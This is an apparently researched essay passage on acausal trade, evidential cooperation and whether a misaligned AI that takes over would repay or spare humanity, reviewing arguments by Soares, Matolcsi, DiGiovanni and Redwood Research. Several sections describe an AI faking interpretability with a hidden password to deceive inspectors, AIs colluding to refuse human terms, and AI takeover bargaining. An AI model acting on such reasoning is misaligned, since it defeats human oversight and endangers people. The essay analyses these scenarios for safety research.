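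The correlation could also be weak because of how humans make decisions. ECL gives us leverage only through decisions that we make because we have thought about ECL. Someone who spares a pi-calculator out of kindness may be evidence that kind agents exist elsewhere, but she would have spared it anyway, so the argument has changed nothing. The relevant partners are therefore agents who have considered some version of the same argument and been moved by it. A superintelligent AI may consistently act on such an argument, while a human may accept it one day and forget it a few days later. In that case, the human's choice would reflect her mood more than the argument, so it would be weak evidence of what superintelligent AIs conclude.

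### How easily does the link break?

Buhler bases his argument on that kind of messiness. He imagines Alice, a young woman who wants to spend her career reducing the risk of extreme suffering on a vast scale. After hearing a talk by Oesterheld, she wonders whether she should change her plans. ECL can change them only if some of the agents whose decisions are linked with hers have different values from hers, and if she can find out what those values are, how common each one is, and how to act on that information.

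A shared decision theory is not enough to link two agents' choices. The agents must also form their beliefs in sufficiently similar ways and have come across compatible evidence. Buhler thinks we underestimate how contrived these conditions are. Alice might respond differently to the same point depending on her mood, or on the voice and status of whoever makes it. If two versions of Alice heard the same point on different days and in different ways, their conclusions might not be linked.

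He compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave the same usually have a recent common ancestor. Separate lineages arrive at the same result much less often. He expects linked decisions to be rarer still among agents with unrelated origins, because so many conditions have to hold at once. Most agents linked with Alice would then have a history like hers and probably similar values. A few agents with different histories might also be linked with her, but to learn their values she would need simulations accurate enough to track the effects of tiny differences. If she acts on a guess, he thinks she is more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain from trade.

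The fragility of the correlation between agents' decisions weakens the case for ECL less than Buhler suggests. For simplicity, he treats the correlation as all or nothing, but ECL can work with a partial one. Alice's reason to cooperate depends on how strongly her decision correlates with the decisions of agents with other values, relative to those of people like her. If her decision depends on what she had for lunch, it is poor evidence about both groups. If butterfly effects weaken both correlations in the same proportion, then in a large enough universe she has as much reason to cooperate as before.

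Common ancestry is more damaging, because it would strengthen the link to agents with her values but not to agents with different ones. But the comparison with animals can also support the opposite conclusion, because separate lineages can arrive at the same result when a problem has few good solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, both evolved eyes with a lens. If there are few good ways to reason about prisoner's dilemmas, unrelated minds might end up with the same one. Philosophers' disagreement about Newcomb's problem is some evidence that humans, at least, haven't yet settled on one way of reasoning.

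Buhler wrote the piece in June 2023 and posted it later with a warning that he had overstated his views and no longer agreed with all of it. He said that DiGiovanni's essay on why ECL might not guide action supersedes it and makes the same case better.

DiGiovanni's doubts apply to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right about superintelligences, the trade between humans and AIs faces a problem on the AIs' side as well as the humans'. Even if humans had good reason to think that their choices were evidence about distant AIs, those AIs would mostly see their own choices as evidence about AIs that share their goals, and would have little reason to promote human goals. DiGiovanni later commented that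 his case "basically holds up", although he considered it less important than other subjects his readers could think about.

ECL can have practical consequences even if agents are "much more correlated" with those who share their values. Finnveden's guess of one third for aliens makes agents three times as correlated with those who share their values, and his 10% makes them up to ten times as correlated, yet he draws practical conclusions from both. At 10%, a favour is still worth doing if it gives the other side more than ten times what we give up. DiGiovanni's conclusion follows only if the ratio is so low that we can't find any favours that benefit the other side enough relative to what we give up, or if we can't tell which favours do. Buhler's point about unpredictable values supports the second possibility, and it is probably the stronger half of his case when applied to AIs.

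### Would AIs all end up reasoning the same way?

The link between human and AI choices might be stronger if every sufficiently capable AI settled on the same decision theory. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues against expecting this of AIs that bargain with each other. He says some may never consult logical decision theory (LDT), and he finds it "super unrealistic" to suppose that those that do would base a high-stakes decision solely on what a decision theory recommends, since their other beliefs and habits will matter too.

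An AI may even have a reason to make its demands independent of its counterpart's, if it can. A counterpart that expects the AI to demand a large share regardless may settle for a small one. This incentive should be weaker in ECL, where the counterpart never observes anything and so can't give way. An AI that follows EDT would also have to treat its own move to independence as evidence that others are doing the same.

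In the comments, a reader suggested that competition would push AIs towards acausal reasoning, since CDT agents gain by committing in advance and would end up behaving much like LDT agents. DiGiovanni replied that competition favours agents whose commitments cause others to treat them well, but doesn't favour, and may well eliminate, agents who make sacrifices where nobody's prediction depends on their commitment. The reader thought agents would have reason to commit in those cases too, or would lose resources if they didn't.

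DiGiovanni's argument is the stronger one where ECL is concerned. An AI's developers may reward it for being a reliable partner to people and programs that can observe it, but they will never receive a training signal from another galaxy. If AIs come to care about correlations with distant agents, it will probably be because they generalized from nearby cases or because somebody persuaded them.

LDT doesn't avoid the question of resemblance, because it still lacks a rule for which agents count as running the same procedure. DiGiovanni also rejects its starting point, that you should regard yourself as an algorithm over and above the particular being you are. He thinks this is a substantive claim, not just a more general way of looking at things. A follower of EDT can agree with him and still treat her choice as evidence of another agent's. But two followers of EDT may disagree about how strong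 that evidence is, and no direct observation would show which of them is right.

### Knowing too much to cooperate

An AI that already knows how civilizations at our stage behave learns little about them from its own choice, so under evidential decision theory it has little reason to devote a galaxy to human values.

Suppose an AI has learned how a million young civilizations decided. By the formula at the start of this section, its own choice then changes its estimate for the next one by about one part in a million. If it has seen only seven other AIs like itself decide, its choice changes its estimate for the next such AI by 10 percentage points. Its choice is therefore about 100,000 times better as evidence about AIs like itself than as evidence about us. Even if our choice were perfect evidence of the AI's, a two-sided deal would need gains from trade of about 100,000 to 1 under the condition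 in the last section.

An AI that knew as much about one group as the other would have a much more balanced ratio, but an AI's knowledge is likely to be lopsided. A powerful AI can simulate many civilizations smaller than itself but can't fully simulate its equals. Humans are in a better position because we know almost nothing about either group.

Only some knowledge does this kind of damage. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a collection of answers to objections, tentatively suggests that learning a lot about your partner is good in classic acausal trade but bad in ECL, perhaps because you learn different kinds of things. This seems right. If we learn that distant AIs want digits of pi, we become better at helping them, but if we learn what they have already decided, our choice stops being evidence about it.

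A version of the problem arises even for someone who knows nothing about the rest of the universe. Philosophers call it the tickle defence. In one example, a gene causes both a craving for cigarettes and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. If you already feel the craving (the "tickle"), lighting a cigarette gives you no further evidence about your genes. DiGiovanni thinks the same reasoning rules out most supposed everyday examples of Newcomb's problem once we account for what people already know. Applied to ECL, the defence would be that when Alice notices how much the argument appeals to her, she has already learned most of what she could learn from her decision about people like her. She could answer that she doesn't know what she will decide until she finishes deliberating. That answer is fair if the decision is hard, but weaker if she has agreed with the argument from the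 start.

An AI that follows EDT might protect itself by rewriting its own decision procedure before it learns too much. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that the rewritten AI tries to benefit those whom the original was correlated with at the moment of the rewrite, and doesn't cooperate on the basis of any new correlations. It can then safely look for more evidence about who they were and change whom it helps accordingly.

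The order of events therefore matters a lot. If an AI considers cooperation and commits to it while still ignorant, later knowledge needn't undo the arrangement. If it studies the universe first and decision theory later, young civilizations may no longer be part of the trade by the time it considers them. Finnveden says that under every formal decision theory we have, an agent can be harmed by learning more. He raises the possibility of keeping early AIs away from these questions until they and we are more competent, since both can make mistakes about what to learn and when to commit. But an AI kept from thinking about ECL until it knows a great deal might by then have no reason to practise it.

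### What language models can tell us

Researchers can at least ask existing AIs about such problems. In 2024, Oesterheld and four colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* for testing language models. Some questions test whether a model understands the subject, and have answers that decision theorists of every school accept, such as what EDT recommends in a given case. Others ask what one should do where the schools disagree, to measure the model's attitude towards the rival theories. Attitudes varied a good deal between models, but more capable models tended to give answers more favourable to EDT, and each model's attitude was fairly consistent across kinds of question.

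This is mildly encouraging for ECL, because it suggests that as the models of that period improved, they didn't all converge on CDT, which would have ended the trade. It is much weaker evidence about correlation. Suppose 80% of humans and 80% of AIs would cooperate in some dilemma. A human and an AI picked at random would make the same choice 68% of the time even if neither's choice were evidence about the other's. That agreement would give a follower of EDT who knew both percentages no reason to cooperate. She needs to know whether an AI is less likely to cooperate if she doesn't, and a survey of AIs' opinions can't show that.

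Tests in which a model plays against its own copy have a different limitation, because a copy is about as similar as a partner can be. Cooperation between the copies shows that the model takes its resemblance to the other player into account, at least when someone describes the situation to it. For ECL, a more informative test would give the same model sharply different goals and check whether changes that made it more willing to compromise under one goal also made it more willing under the others. If they did, its way of reasoning about cooperation would be at least partly separate from its goals. A comparison with humans would require presenting the same unfamiliar arguments to both and checking whether the same ones persuaded them.

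If Buhler's comparison with animals is right, a misaligned AI that learned from human writing might reason more like us than any alien would. But the partners in ECL are distant AIs, which would have learned from the writing of distant species, if they learned from writing at all. Our choice would be evidence about these AIs mainly because it is evidence about their makers. Suppose our choice shifts our estimate of what the makers would do by 10 percentage points, and learning the makers' choice would shift our estimate of what their AI does by 20. If there is no other connection, our choice shifts our estimate for the AI by only 2 points. Even if the AIs resembled their makers very closely, this indirect evidence about the AIs couldn't be stronger than our evidence about the makers.

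## Would a misaligned AI repay the people who released it?

ECL offers humans benefits from distant AIs but none from the AI that takes over here. Some people hope that this AI, once in control, would also give people on Earth a share of what it gains, perhaps a few stars, in return for being released. They expect it to reason by LDT, and LDT agents supposedly keep such bargains.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote two of the decision theory papers discussed earlier, thinks this hope rests on a misreading of the theory. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), he changes Newcomb's problem so that the opaque box always contains $1,000,000, whatever the player does. An LDT agent then takes both boxes. It takes one box in the original problem only because the contents depend on its choice. Similarly, an LDT agent defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written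 on it, unless it expects to meet other players who care how it treats rocks.

An AI that wants only paperclips, Soares's usual example, will repay humans only if repaying gets it more paperclips. Once it controls everything, a gift to humans reduces the number of paperclips it can make. Repaying them can still be the better policy if their decision to release the AI depended on whether it would repay them.

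### How much would the AI give back?

A little algebra, which is not Soares's, shows how strong that dependence has to be. Suppose humans release the AI with probability p if it would later repay a share h of its resources, and with probability q if it would keep everything. If it values resources linearly and gets nothing unless humans release it, repaying is worth p(1 − h) and keeping everything is worth q. Repaying is therefore better when

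p(1 − h) > q.

The AI breaks even at a share of 1 − q/p.

| Chance of release if it would repay (p) | Chance of release if it wouldn't (q) | Share at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 80% | 79.2% | 1% |
| 80% | 72% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 8% | 90% |

To get half the universe, humans have to be more than twice as likely to release an AI that would repay them as one that wouldn't. A very small share requires only a very slight difference, but p still has to be greater than q.

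Soares describes someone who looks at an AI's code and guesses that there is a 50% chance it will give humans half the universe. She releases it because an expected 25% of the universe seems better than what she would get from the next AI. But she would have made the same guess about an AI that was going to betray her, so her decision doesn't depend on whether the AI will repay her, and it owes her nothing. Soares expects the real decision to be even less discerning, with some bureaucracy releasing the AI because a competitor is close behind.

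Humans also have to care about the share the AI would give them. The people in charge might base their decision on whether the AI would spare one star if they mainly want to survive, but not if they mainly want human values to shape the galaxies. One of Soares's commenters would gladly choose a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including the commenter and loved ones, over a 99% chance of human extinction and a 1% chance of anything at all. Someone with those preferences could base the decision on a very small share, if they could tell which AIs would give it.

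### Reading the AI's mind

Agents that can read each other's minds can make this sort of bargain. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it. Researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute proved in 2014 that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their source code differs.

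Humans can't prove anything comparable about a neural network. An AI that would repay them has a reason to make its mind easy to read, but Soares thinks it has an even stronger reason to fake being readable. He imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that humans can't interpret. The AI cooperates with anyone who can find the password, and an alien superintelligence can. Humans see a mind that looks mostly trustworthy, with a few parts they don't understand, and they release it. The AI then betrays them and can still trade with the aliens.

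To estimate q, then, we need to know how often humans would catch this AI using its best disguise, not how often they catch ordinary dishonest AIs. If the disguise always works, q is as high as p, even if humans usually catch clumsier liars.

The humans also inspect a young AI, while a much more capable one decides whether to repay them. If Anyone Builds It compares this to adults who don't feel bound by promises they made at the age of four, though it warns against taking the analogy too far. A sincere AI may be wrong about what it will do later, and even a perfect lie detector wouldn't catch that error. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's honest predictions of its later conduct are right 60% of the time, and that humans release it 90% of the time when it predicts repayment and 30% when it doesn't. Then p is 66% and q is 54%, so the mature AI would repay at most 18%. If its predictions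 were always right, it would repay up to 67%.

### Would it spare a single star?

Soares argues that humans might not get even one star, even if almost any dependence is enough for a small share. One star is such a small part of the reachable universe that, by his estimate, the AI would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence to justify keeping it, or odds of about 1 in 4 × 10²². He thinks a superintelligence could become that confident that humans hadn't looked in the right place. It could use a star's worth of resources to study how humans think, scan their brains, and check whether they had noticed things like the password.

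Even if humans occasionally look in the right place, the AI does better to repay only the humans who really checked than to repay everybody. Suppose humans check one AI in a thousand and otherwise release the AI regardless. On average q is then 0.1% lower than p, which seems to justify repaying up to 0.1%. But humans who didn't check can't tell whether the AI would repay everybody or only those who checked, so they release it just as often and get nothing. If Anyone Builds It compares such an AI to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Choosing a policy in advance, as UDT recommends, doesn't get these humans the star, because an AI choosing in advance would choose to repay only those who checked.

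The figure of 75 coin tosses is less certain. The AI could learn from brain scans what its makers looked at and thought, but it also has to decide what it means for their choice to depend on its own, and LDT has no agreed rule for that. One commenter suggested that some AIs might see logical correlations almost everywhere while others saw them only with near-exact copies, and that both kinds might keep their view after reflection. An AI of the first kind might never become that confident that its makers' choice was independent of its own.

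The same commenter didn't expect this to help humans, because a vague correlation could just as easily be in the wrong direction. An AI that intended to repay might be candid about its strange goals and alarm its makers, while one that intended to cheat would act as reassuring as possible. Then q would be higher than p, and the AI would have no reason to repay even one star.

Another commenter agreed with Soares about large shares but thought that misaligned AIs were somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what existing humans want. On Soares's scale, a trillionth is about 38 billion stars. But the commenter was considering trade more broadly, including payments from third parties, so this estimate doesn't show that an AI would repay its makers. An AI that spent this much on humans might still kill hundreds of millions of them while fighting for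 control or racing against other AIs.

### What if the AI doesn't need every star?

Some AIs might value each additional galaxy less than the last. The condition for repayment is then p × u(1 − h) > q × u(1), where u is how much the AI values a given share of the universe. With square-root returns, humans can get half the universe if q is below 71% of p, compared with 50% with linear returns. Diminishing returns make almost no difference to the single star, because the AI would need only one more coin toss's worth of evidence to justify keeping it.

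Much more sharply diminishing returns would matter. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value wealth according to

u(w) = 1 − e<sup>−αw</sup>,

where w is wealth in dollars and α is 0.01 in the main example. Suppose the whole universe were worth only $1 million to such an AI. Giving away half would reduce its utility by about e<sup>−5000</sup>, so it would need more than 7,000 coin tosses' worth of evidence to justify keeping that half. Human inspectors might well have a large enough effect on its chances of release to meet so low a standard.

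But if p exactly equals q, even this AI gains nothing by repaying humans. Diminishing returns reduce what it loses by repaying them, but don't give it a reason to do so. It might also prefer to use its spare galaxies to protect what it already has.

*Risk-Averse AIs* uses risk aversion for a different purpose, paying AIs not to rebel. An AI that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over would want more than half the universe as payment. The risk-averse AI would accept about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would pay. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thinks the case for offering deals is extremely strong because AIs might have diminishing returns and so accept very small payments. But the paper acknowledges that the method fails if an AI thinks it is more likely to win a rebellion than to receive its payment. The method therefore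 wouldn't work on an AI that has already taken over.

### Might it repay them anyway?

Humans sometimes keep promises to people who can no longer help or punish them. *If Anyone Builds It* explains this as an instinct that evolved because a good reputation is useful among people who deal with each other repeatedly. The page predicts that AI training will produce something different, and notes that even humans often break their word to much weaker parties, as European colonizers did when they broke treaties with Native Americans. It accepts that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep some deals. If a superintelligence kept that habit, humans might benefit, but because of the AI's values rather than its decision theory.

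One commenter on Soares's post hoped that a fully developed version of UDT would tell agents to choose as though they didn't yet know which agent they were. An AI reasoning that way might treat humans well because it could have been one of them, whether or not they had inspected it. This resembles the policy behind Christiano's exchange of worlds. The commenter said the idea might be crazy. Another commenter shared the intuition but saw no reason why an AI would need to reason like this to take over, so humans would probably have to build this reasoning in from the start.

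### Could a rival AI offer a better deal?

An AI that could repay humans might also be able to trade with another AI. In one commenter's example, AI A wants paperclips, and humans will release it only if it will give them half the universe. Another lab is about to release AI B, which wants staples, without that condition. A could refuse the humans' terms on the understanding that B, after taking over, will turn three quarters of the universe into paperclips. A then gets 75% instead of 50%, and B gets 25% instead of nothing. The same trade works for any share the humans demand, because the AIs can divide that share between themselves.

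But this deal also has a repayment problem, because B will have no reason to repay A after taking over unless A's refusal depended on B's later choice, which requires A to predict the choice of a mind that may not exist yet. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that humans have a large advantage because they can negotiate openly with the early AI, while a later AI would have to rely on acausal or covert coordination. A superintelligent A might manage that coordination anyway, so being outbid is a bigger danger with AIs so capable that humans would have little hope of checking their promises in any case.

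Humans might try to use the competition to their advantage by creating one AI after another until one offered good terms. A commenter replied that all the AIs they might create could share a policy of refusing any deal that gave them less than half the universe. If humans gave in, each possible AI would get half the universe whenever it was the one created, which is far better than the single star it might have accepted without the shared policy. Whether humans would give in depends on how long they could wait.

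### Would it understand what it owed?

Soares also thought that humans would struggle to specify what they wanted in return. In his story, they ask for diamonds, explain that they mean carbon atoms in a tetrahedral pattern, and learn that this is still too vague for an AI that doesn't think in English. The AI also doesn't understand what they mean when they ask it to make them smarter and consult them later.

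That picture is out of date, since language models now follow requests in ordinary English and often infer what people mean from very little. *If Anyone Builds It* argues against such deals without relying on the language problem.

Soares considered an AI trained extensively on human concepts. He worried that if people labelled some outcomes as good that only looked good, the AI would conclude that "good" meant whatever people would label that way. A commenter objected that a superintelligence would know what people had intended, probably better than they did. Another replied that what mattered was what the training data actually pointed to, which could differ from what anyone had intended.

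This worry matters more for alignment than for a bargain. An aligned AI has to want the right thing, but an AI repaying humans only has to know what they would value, and its own goal can still be to make paperclips. If humans would have released it only in return for something they really valued, it has a reason to find out what that is. They would still have to check that it had committed to providing this and not a poor imitation, which is part of the general problem of finding out what the AI is thinking.

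### If humans could verify the bargain, would they need it?

Soares argues that humans who could safely bargain with a misaligned AI wouldn't need to, because they could get an AI that does good things unconditionally instead. Suppose humans can verify both that an AI will keep a complicated bargain and that the result will be good for them. They could then store the AI on a disk unless it writes the code for a second AI that they can verify will spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and 99.9% on what humanity would want after careful reflection. Verifying that an AI will do good things unconditionally should be easier than verifying that it will do them because of a bargain.

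In this plan, the first AI builds the new mind and humans check it, which may be easier than building one. Leaving the building to the AI also saves time, which matters if a rival lab is two months from releasing something dangerous. The first AI might hold out for more than 0.1%, as in the commenter's example, so humans might still have to bargain. But they would be bargaining over a program they could examine before running it, instead of over what a superintelligence will do once nobody can stop it.

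The argument is weaker if humans can verify only imperfectly. Suppose their inspection passes 80% of AIs that would repay and 40% of those that would cheat. In an even mixture of the two, a third of the AIs that passed would be cheats, which is too many to rely on the inspection to certify an AI as aligned. Yet by the formula above, the same inspection is just good enough for a bargain over almost half the universe. The bargain can work because it gives an AI a reason to become one that repays, whereas inspecting for alignment only sorts the AIs that training has already produced.

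An AI that can predict the inspection doesn't have that reason to be honest, because it knows which disguise will pass and has close to a 100% chance of release if it cheats. Soares's conclusion therefore seems right for an AI much more capable than its inspectors, but it doesn't rule out bargains with AIs closer to our level.

### What if the AI pays first?

Redwood Research proposes deals in which the AI helps first and humans pay later. The deals are for misaligned AIs that have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and that expect more capable AIs to replace them. Such an AI might reveal its misalignment, point out security holes or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, humans would donate to a foundation that serves the AI's interests, but hold back most of the money until they had better tools for judging whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

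This is ordinary trade rather than acausal trade, and it reverses the roles in Parfit's desert case. The AI is now the driver, and humans might refuse to pay after reaching the city. They can make themselves more trustworthy by using legal contracts, appointing independent trustees and building a record of paying earlier AIs. The AI still has reason to doubt them, since it has no legal right to own property, its makers may have deceived it about the entire offer, and a technology company has no authority to promise it a galaxy.

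This kind of trade depends on whether humans can check what the AI gives them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* rates evidence of misalignment as the most promising thing to buy, because people can often verify it at once. It gives a much lower rating to a promise not to take over, since almost every copy of the AI would have to keep the promise whenever the stakes were high, and humans might not learn of a breach until too late. It treats credibility as a matter of degree, so a more generous offer can make up for some distrust. An early AI could therefore sell humans evidence that it is misaligned, which they could use to avoid releasing it or a more capable successor.

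## Could distant civilizations or simulators give an AI a reason to spare humans?

An AI that owes its makers nothing might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. Distant civilizations that care about species like ours could do something in their own part of reality that the AI wants, on condition that it leaves humans alive. Alternatively, humans who aligned their AI could simulate AIs that took over, and reward the ones that spared their makers. In both cases, whoever offers the reward gives up resources to help humans on Earth survive.

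### What would a distant payer need?

Finnveden points out that ECL gives an AI a reason to be nice to humans only if some distant agents want civilizations that haven't yet built powerful AI to survive, and want this more than anything else the same resources could achieve. Agents who only want more happiness, or more digits of pi, have no reason to ask an AI to spare humans.

As in any acausal trade, each side also has to predict what the other does. The distant civilization or simulator has to predict whether this particular AI would spare its makers, and the AI has to predict whether the civilization or simulator is giving something in return.

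In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues that a coalition of friendly aliens spread across many universes wouldn't secure half of our universe for us. In return, the coalition would have to fill half a universe with paperclips somewhere else, and making paperclips takes the fewest resources in a universe where a paperclip-making AI is already at work. Similarly, creating flourishing civilizations takes the fewest resources in a universe that already has an aligned AI, so friendly aliens would do most of their good there.

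An AI would give up much less by leaving humans one star, but Soares doubts that anyone would outbid others to secure it for us. Distant agents might care about giant gold obelisks as easily as about humans, and they must divide what they can trade among everything they care about.

His comparison of the resources required is most convincing when whoever offers the trade values flourishing wherever it happens. Someone who wants a particular group of people not to die can't get that by creating happy strangers in another universe. It isn't clear how many distant civilizations care about particular people in this way, but one that barely escaped its own AI seems more likely to than most.

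Aliens could also pressure the AI by refusing to trade with any AI that betrayed its makers. As with the rock marked "cooperate", this could work if such aliens held most of the wealth the AI expected to encounter. Soares doubts that there are many such aliens, and he doesn't think trading with them would be worth half the reachable universe to the AI. The second doubt is weaker if the AI only has to leave humans a single star, because the trade would then need to be worth much less.

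### Could the AI sell us?

Soares allows for one kind of rescue, in which an AI scans human brains before killing everyone and keeps the scans in case it later meets aliens who want them. Kind aliens might buy the scans with resources the AI could turn into paperclips and give the restored humans somewhere to live. He thinks anyone who hopes for rescue through trade should picture this sale, because the buyer and seller can meet and don't need acausal reasoning.

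Storing scans of human minds would take far fewer resources than leaving us a star. But the people on Earth would still die, and philosophers disagree about whether a restored copy would be the same person. The AI would also trade the scans to whoever offered the most in return, and that party might want human minds for reasons other than kindness.

### Offers and threats

Soares also rejects several plans to influence an AI by making it doubt whether it is in the real world. In one, humans ask the AI for half the universe and promise to use their half to run many copies of it, rewarding each copy that shares. The AI can't tell whether it is the original or a copy. Suppose the rewards total 1% of the universe. An AI that takes everything gets 100%, because the humans never get the chance to run any copies. An AI that shares gets the half it kept plus the 1% in rewards, or 51%, so it does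 better by taking everything.

In another plan, the AI cares only about its own sensory rewards. The few humans who survive in lucky futures run an enormous number of copies of it and reward only the copies that don't betray them. Soares calls this a threat because the humans spend resources making the AI worse off to change what it does. He expects LDT agents to ignore threats, since an agent that gives in will attract more of them. He thinks humans who justify the threat by saying it might work have already lost, because they would have to carry it out even if they knew it would achieve nothing.

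An offer, by contrast, leaves the AI better off than it would have been if the other party had ignored it. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, agrees with Soares about both plans but thinks that humans could make a real offer if they asked for less and paid from somewhere else. The earliest version of the idea he knows of is a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. His own version goes as follows:

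1. Some humans succeed in aligning their AI and spread across much of the universe. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, convincing enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
2. When a misaligned AI takes over in a simulation, they watch what it does. To pass, it has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It also has to rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
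3. It has to do this before it becomes capable enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. Trying to find out early counts as failing.
4. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the world outside. One that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

An AI that takes over in the real world can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing humans loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated. An AI that values every planet equally should therefore spare them if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that it is in such a simulation. It can then conquer everything else. It may eventually realize that its world was real, but by then it can no longer harm the humans.

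The reward comes from worlds where humans succeeded, so it can be larger than what the AI gives up. That was impossible in the plan worth 0.51. Matolcsi also wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it exists, even if it fails the test, so that nobody can call the arrangement a threat. Soares replied that it would still threaten an AI that cares about its average experience over all its copies, because the simulations would add many copies that get less than a universe. An AI that only wants paperclips would still gain from ten extra planets.

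### How large does the reward have to be?

Let s be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation that rewards sparing humans. Let r be the reward, and c what sparing them costs the AI if the world is real, both as shares of the reachable universe. An AI that values resources linearly should spare humans when

s × r > (1 − s) × c.

For example, if s is 1%, r is one billionth and c is one trillionth, the left side is 10<sup>−11</sup> and the right side is about 10<sup>−12</sup>, so the expected gain from sparing humans is about ten times the expected loss.

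A trillionth of the reachable universe is far more than one planet, but the AI may lose more from delay than from giving up the Earth. It might expand fastest by turning the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, and keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe passes out of reach every year. If aliens are also expanding towards us, Matolcsi thinks the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million from a year's delay. With s still at 1%, the reward for sparing humans would have to be more than one part in 50 million to make up for a year's delay on Ord's estimate, and about one part in a million at Matolcsi's upper limit. A reward of one billionth would be much too small in either case.

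It might seem that the simulators could solve this by running more simulations, which would raise s. Suppose, though, that a fraction p of civilizations like ours succeed, and that each spends a share t of its resources on rewards, divided equally among N simulations. There are then pN simulated takeovers for every 1 − p real ones, and each reward is t/N. Putting these into the condition above makes N cancel out:

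p × t > (1 − p) × c.

Doubling the number of simulations doubles the odds that the AI is in one and halves what it can expect to receive if it is. The table shows what share of their resources the successful civilizations would have to use.

| Civilizations that succeed (p) | Share they must spend (t) if c is one trillionth | Share they must spend (t) if c is one part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
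| 50% | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 9 in a trillion | 9 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | everything |

Soares and another commenter, Oliver Habryka, argued that the number of simulations makes no difference and that the proposal amounts to an acausal trade between worlds where humans win and worlds where they lose. Matolcsi largely agreed for AIs that maximize expected resources. He still wanted to run the simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason less consistently and care more about probably being in a simulation than about the size of the reward.

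### How often do humans succeed?

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches. Soares distinguishes the fraction of branches in which humans align AI, which is p in the table, from our own credence that they will. You might think there is a 20% chance of success because you don't know how hard alignment is, even though nearly all the branches from here end the same way. If success takes 75 lucky coin tosses, humans in the branches that survive couldn't obtain even one star for those in the branches that fail, even by trading away everything they had.

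Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought this far too pessimistic. Quantum chance affects who is born and who falls ill, and it could affect whether a war halts chip production. Greenblatt supposed that Soares's existence lowered the risk of takeover by only 1 in 10 billion. A single lucky event can produce another person as useful as Soares, so 75 such events should improve the odds by much more than 1 in 2<sup>75</sup>. Soares answered that he meant the figure for people who can already hear the AI's factories coming. He still guessed that, if Earth is doomed, it would take more than 75 such events to save it now, but said he hadn't thought about it in detail. He agreed that 75 would very likely be enough if they had started 50 years ago.

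The objection to such tiny odds is convincing, but it doesn't show that p is large enough. Greenblatt himself said that trade would be "rough" if only one branch in 10 billion survived. By the formula above, the survivors would have to give up 1% of their resources to compensate an AI for losing one trillionth of its own, and they couldn't compensate it for a year's delay.

Aliens could help, because p needn't refer only to humans. Greenblatt describes three planets whose inhabitants all want to survive. Each has an independent 50% chance of losing control to its AI, and each agrees to spend up to a thousandth of its future resources on rescuing the others if it keeps control. Everyone then survives unless all three lose control, which has a one in eight chance of happening. To take part, a civilization has to follow something like UDT and help the others even after it learns that it kept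 control.

Soares compared humans in this pool to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who wants to buy cancer insurance on the same terms as everybody else. The others would realize they don't smoke and find better partners. He also worried that failures would be correlated. If alignment is too hard for civilizations at our level, almost everyone in the pool fails together. Greenblatt replied that even in the worst tenth of cases he would expect more than 0.1% of civilizations that looked about as competent as ours to survive, which the table suggests would be enough. The title of a May 2025 post that links to Matolcsi's is a question about whether civilizations should randomize if one survivor can rescue the others. Randomizing could make sense because it would make them less likely to fail in the same way.

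James Faville, who also commented, gave a 30% chance that if humanity didn't survive a misaligned AI in some easier way, it would survive to a substantial extent through some form of insurance. This was a rough personal guess, not based on a model.

### Would the survivors pay?

Matolcsi accepts that his plan is a bad trade for someone who values every galaxy equally, since it gives up ten planets in one world to save one in another. He still supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he thinks a few people with that motive would be enough. If every living person eventually got an equal share of the universe, 80 people could provide one part in 100 million of it by giving up their entire shares.

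But anyone able to keep the bargain will already be safe. Matolcsi feared that after a million years of safety his future self would lose interest in it, so he tried to commit himself in advance. Wei Dai objected that this was just one agent making demands of another, like a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a promise if it took only one hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai replied that we find it easy to give up a small share of our money because each extra dollar matters less to us, whereas future utilitarians might value the last galaxy as much as the first.

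Another commenter, Buck, said that acausal trade may be too dangerous for anyone to make strong promises about it now, and that Matolcsi should promise only to think carefully about the argument later. Matolcsi ended up making a weaker promise to support the plan if nobody had found a serious objection and it needed only a small share of the universe.

The AI can weigh an uncertain reward for sparing humans by multiplying it by the chance that anyone provides it. If that chance is 10%, the reward has to be ten times as large as a guaranteed one would be. The civilizations that survive AI could easily provide that much if a large share of civilizations survive, but their willingness to do so matters much more if few do.

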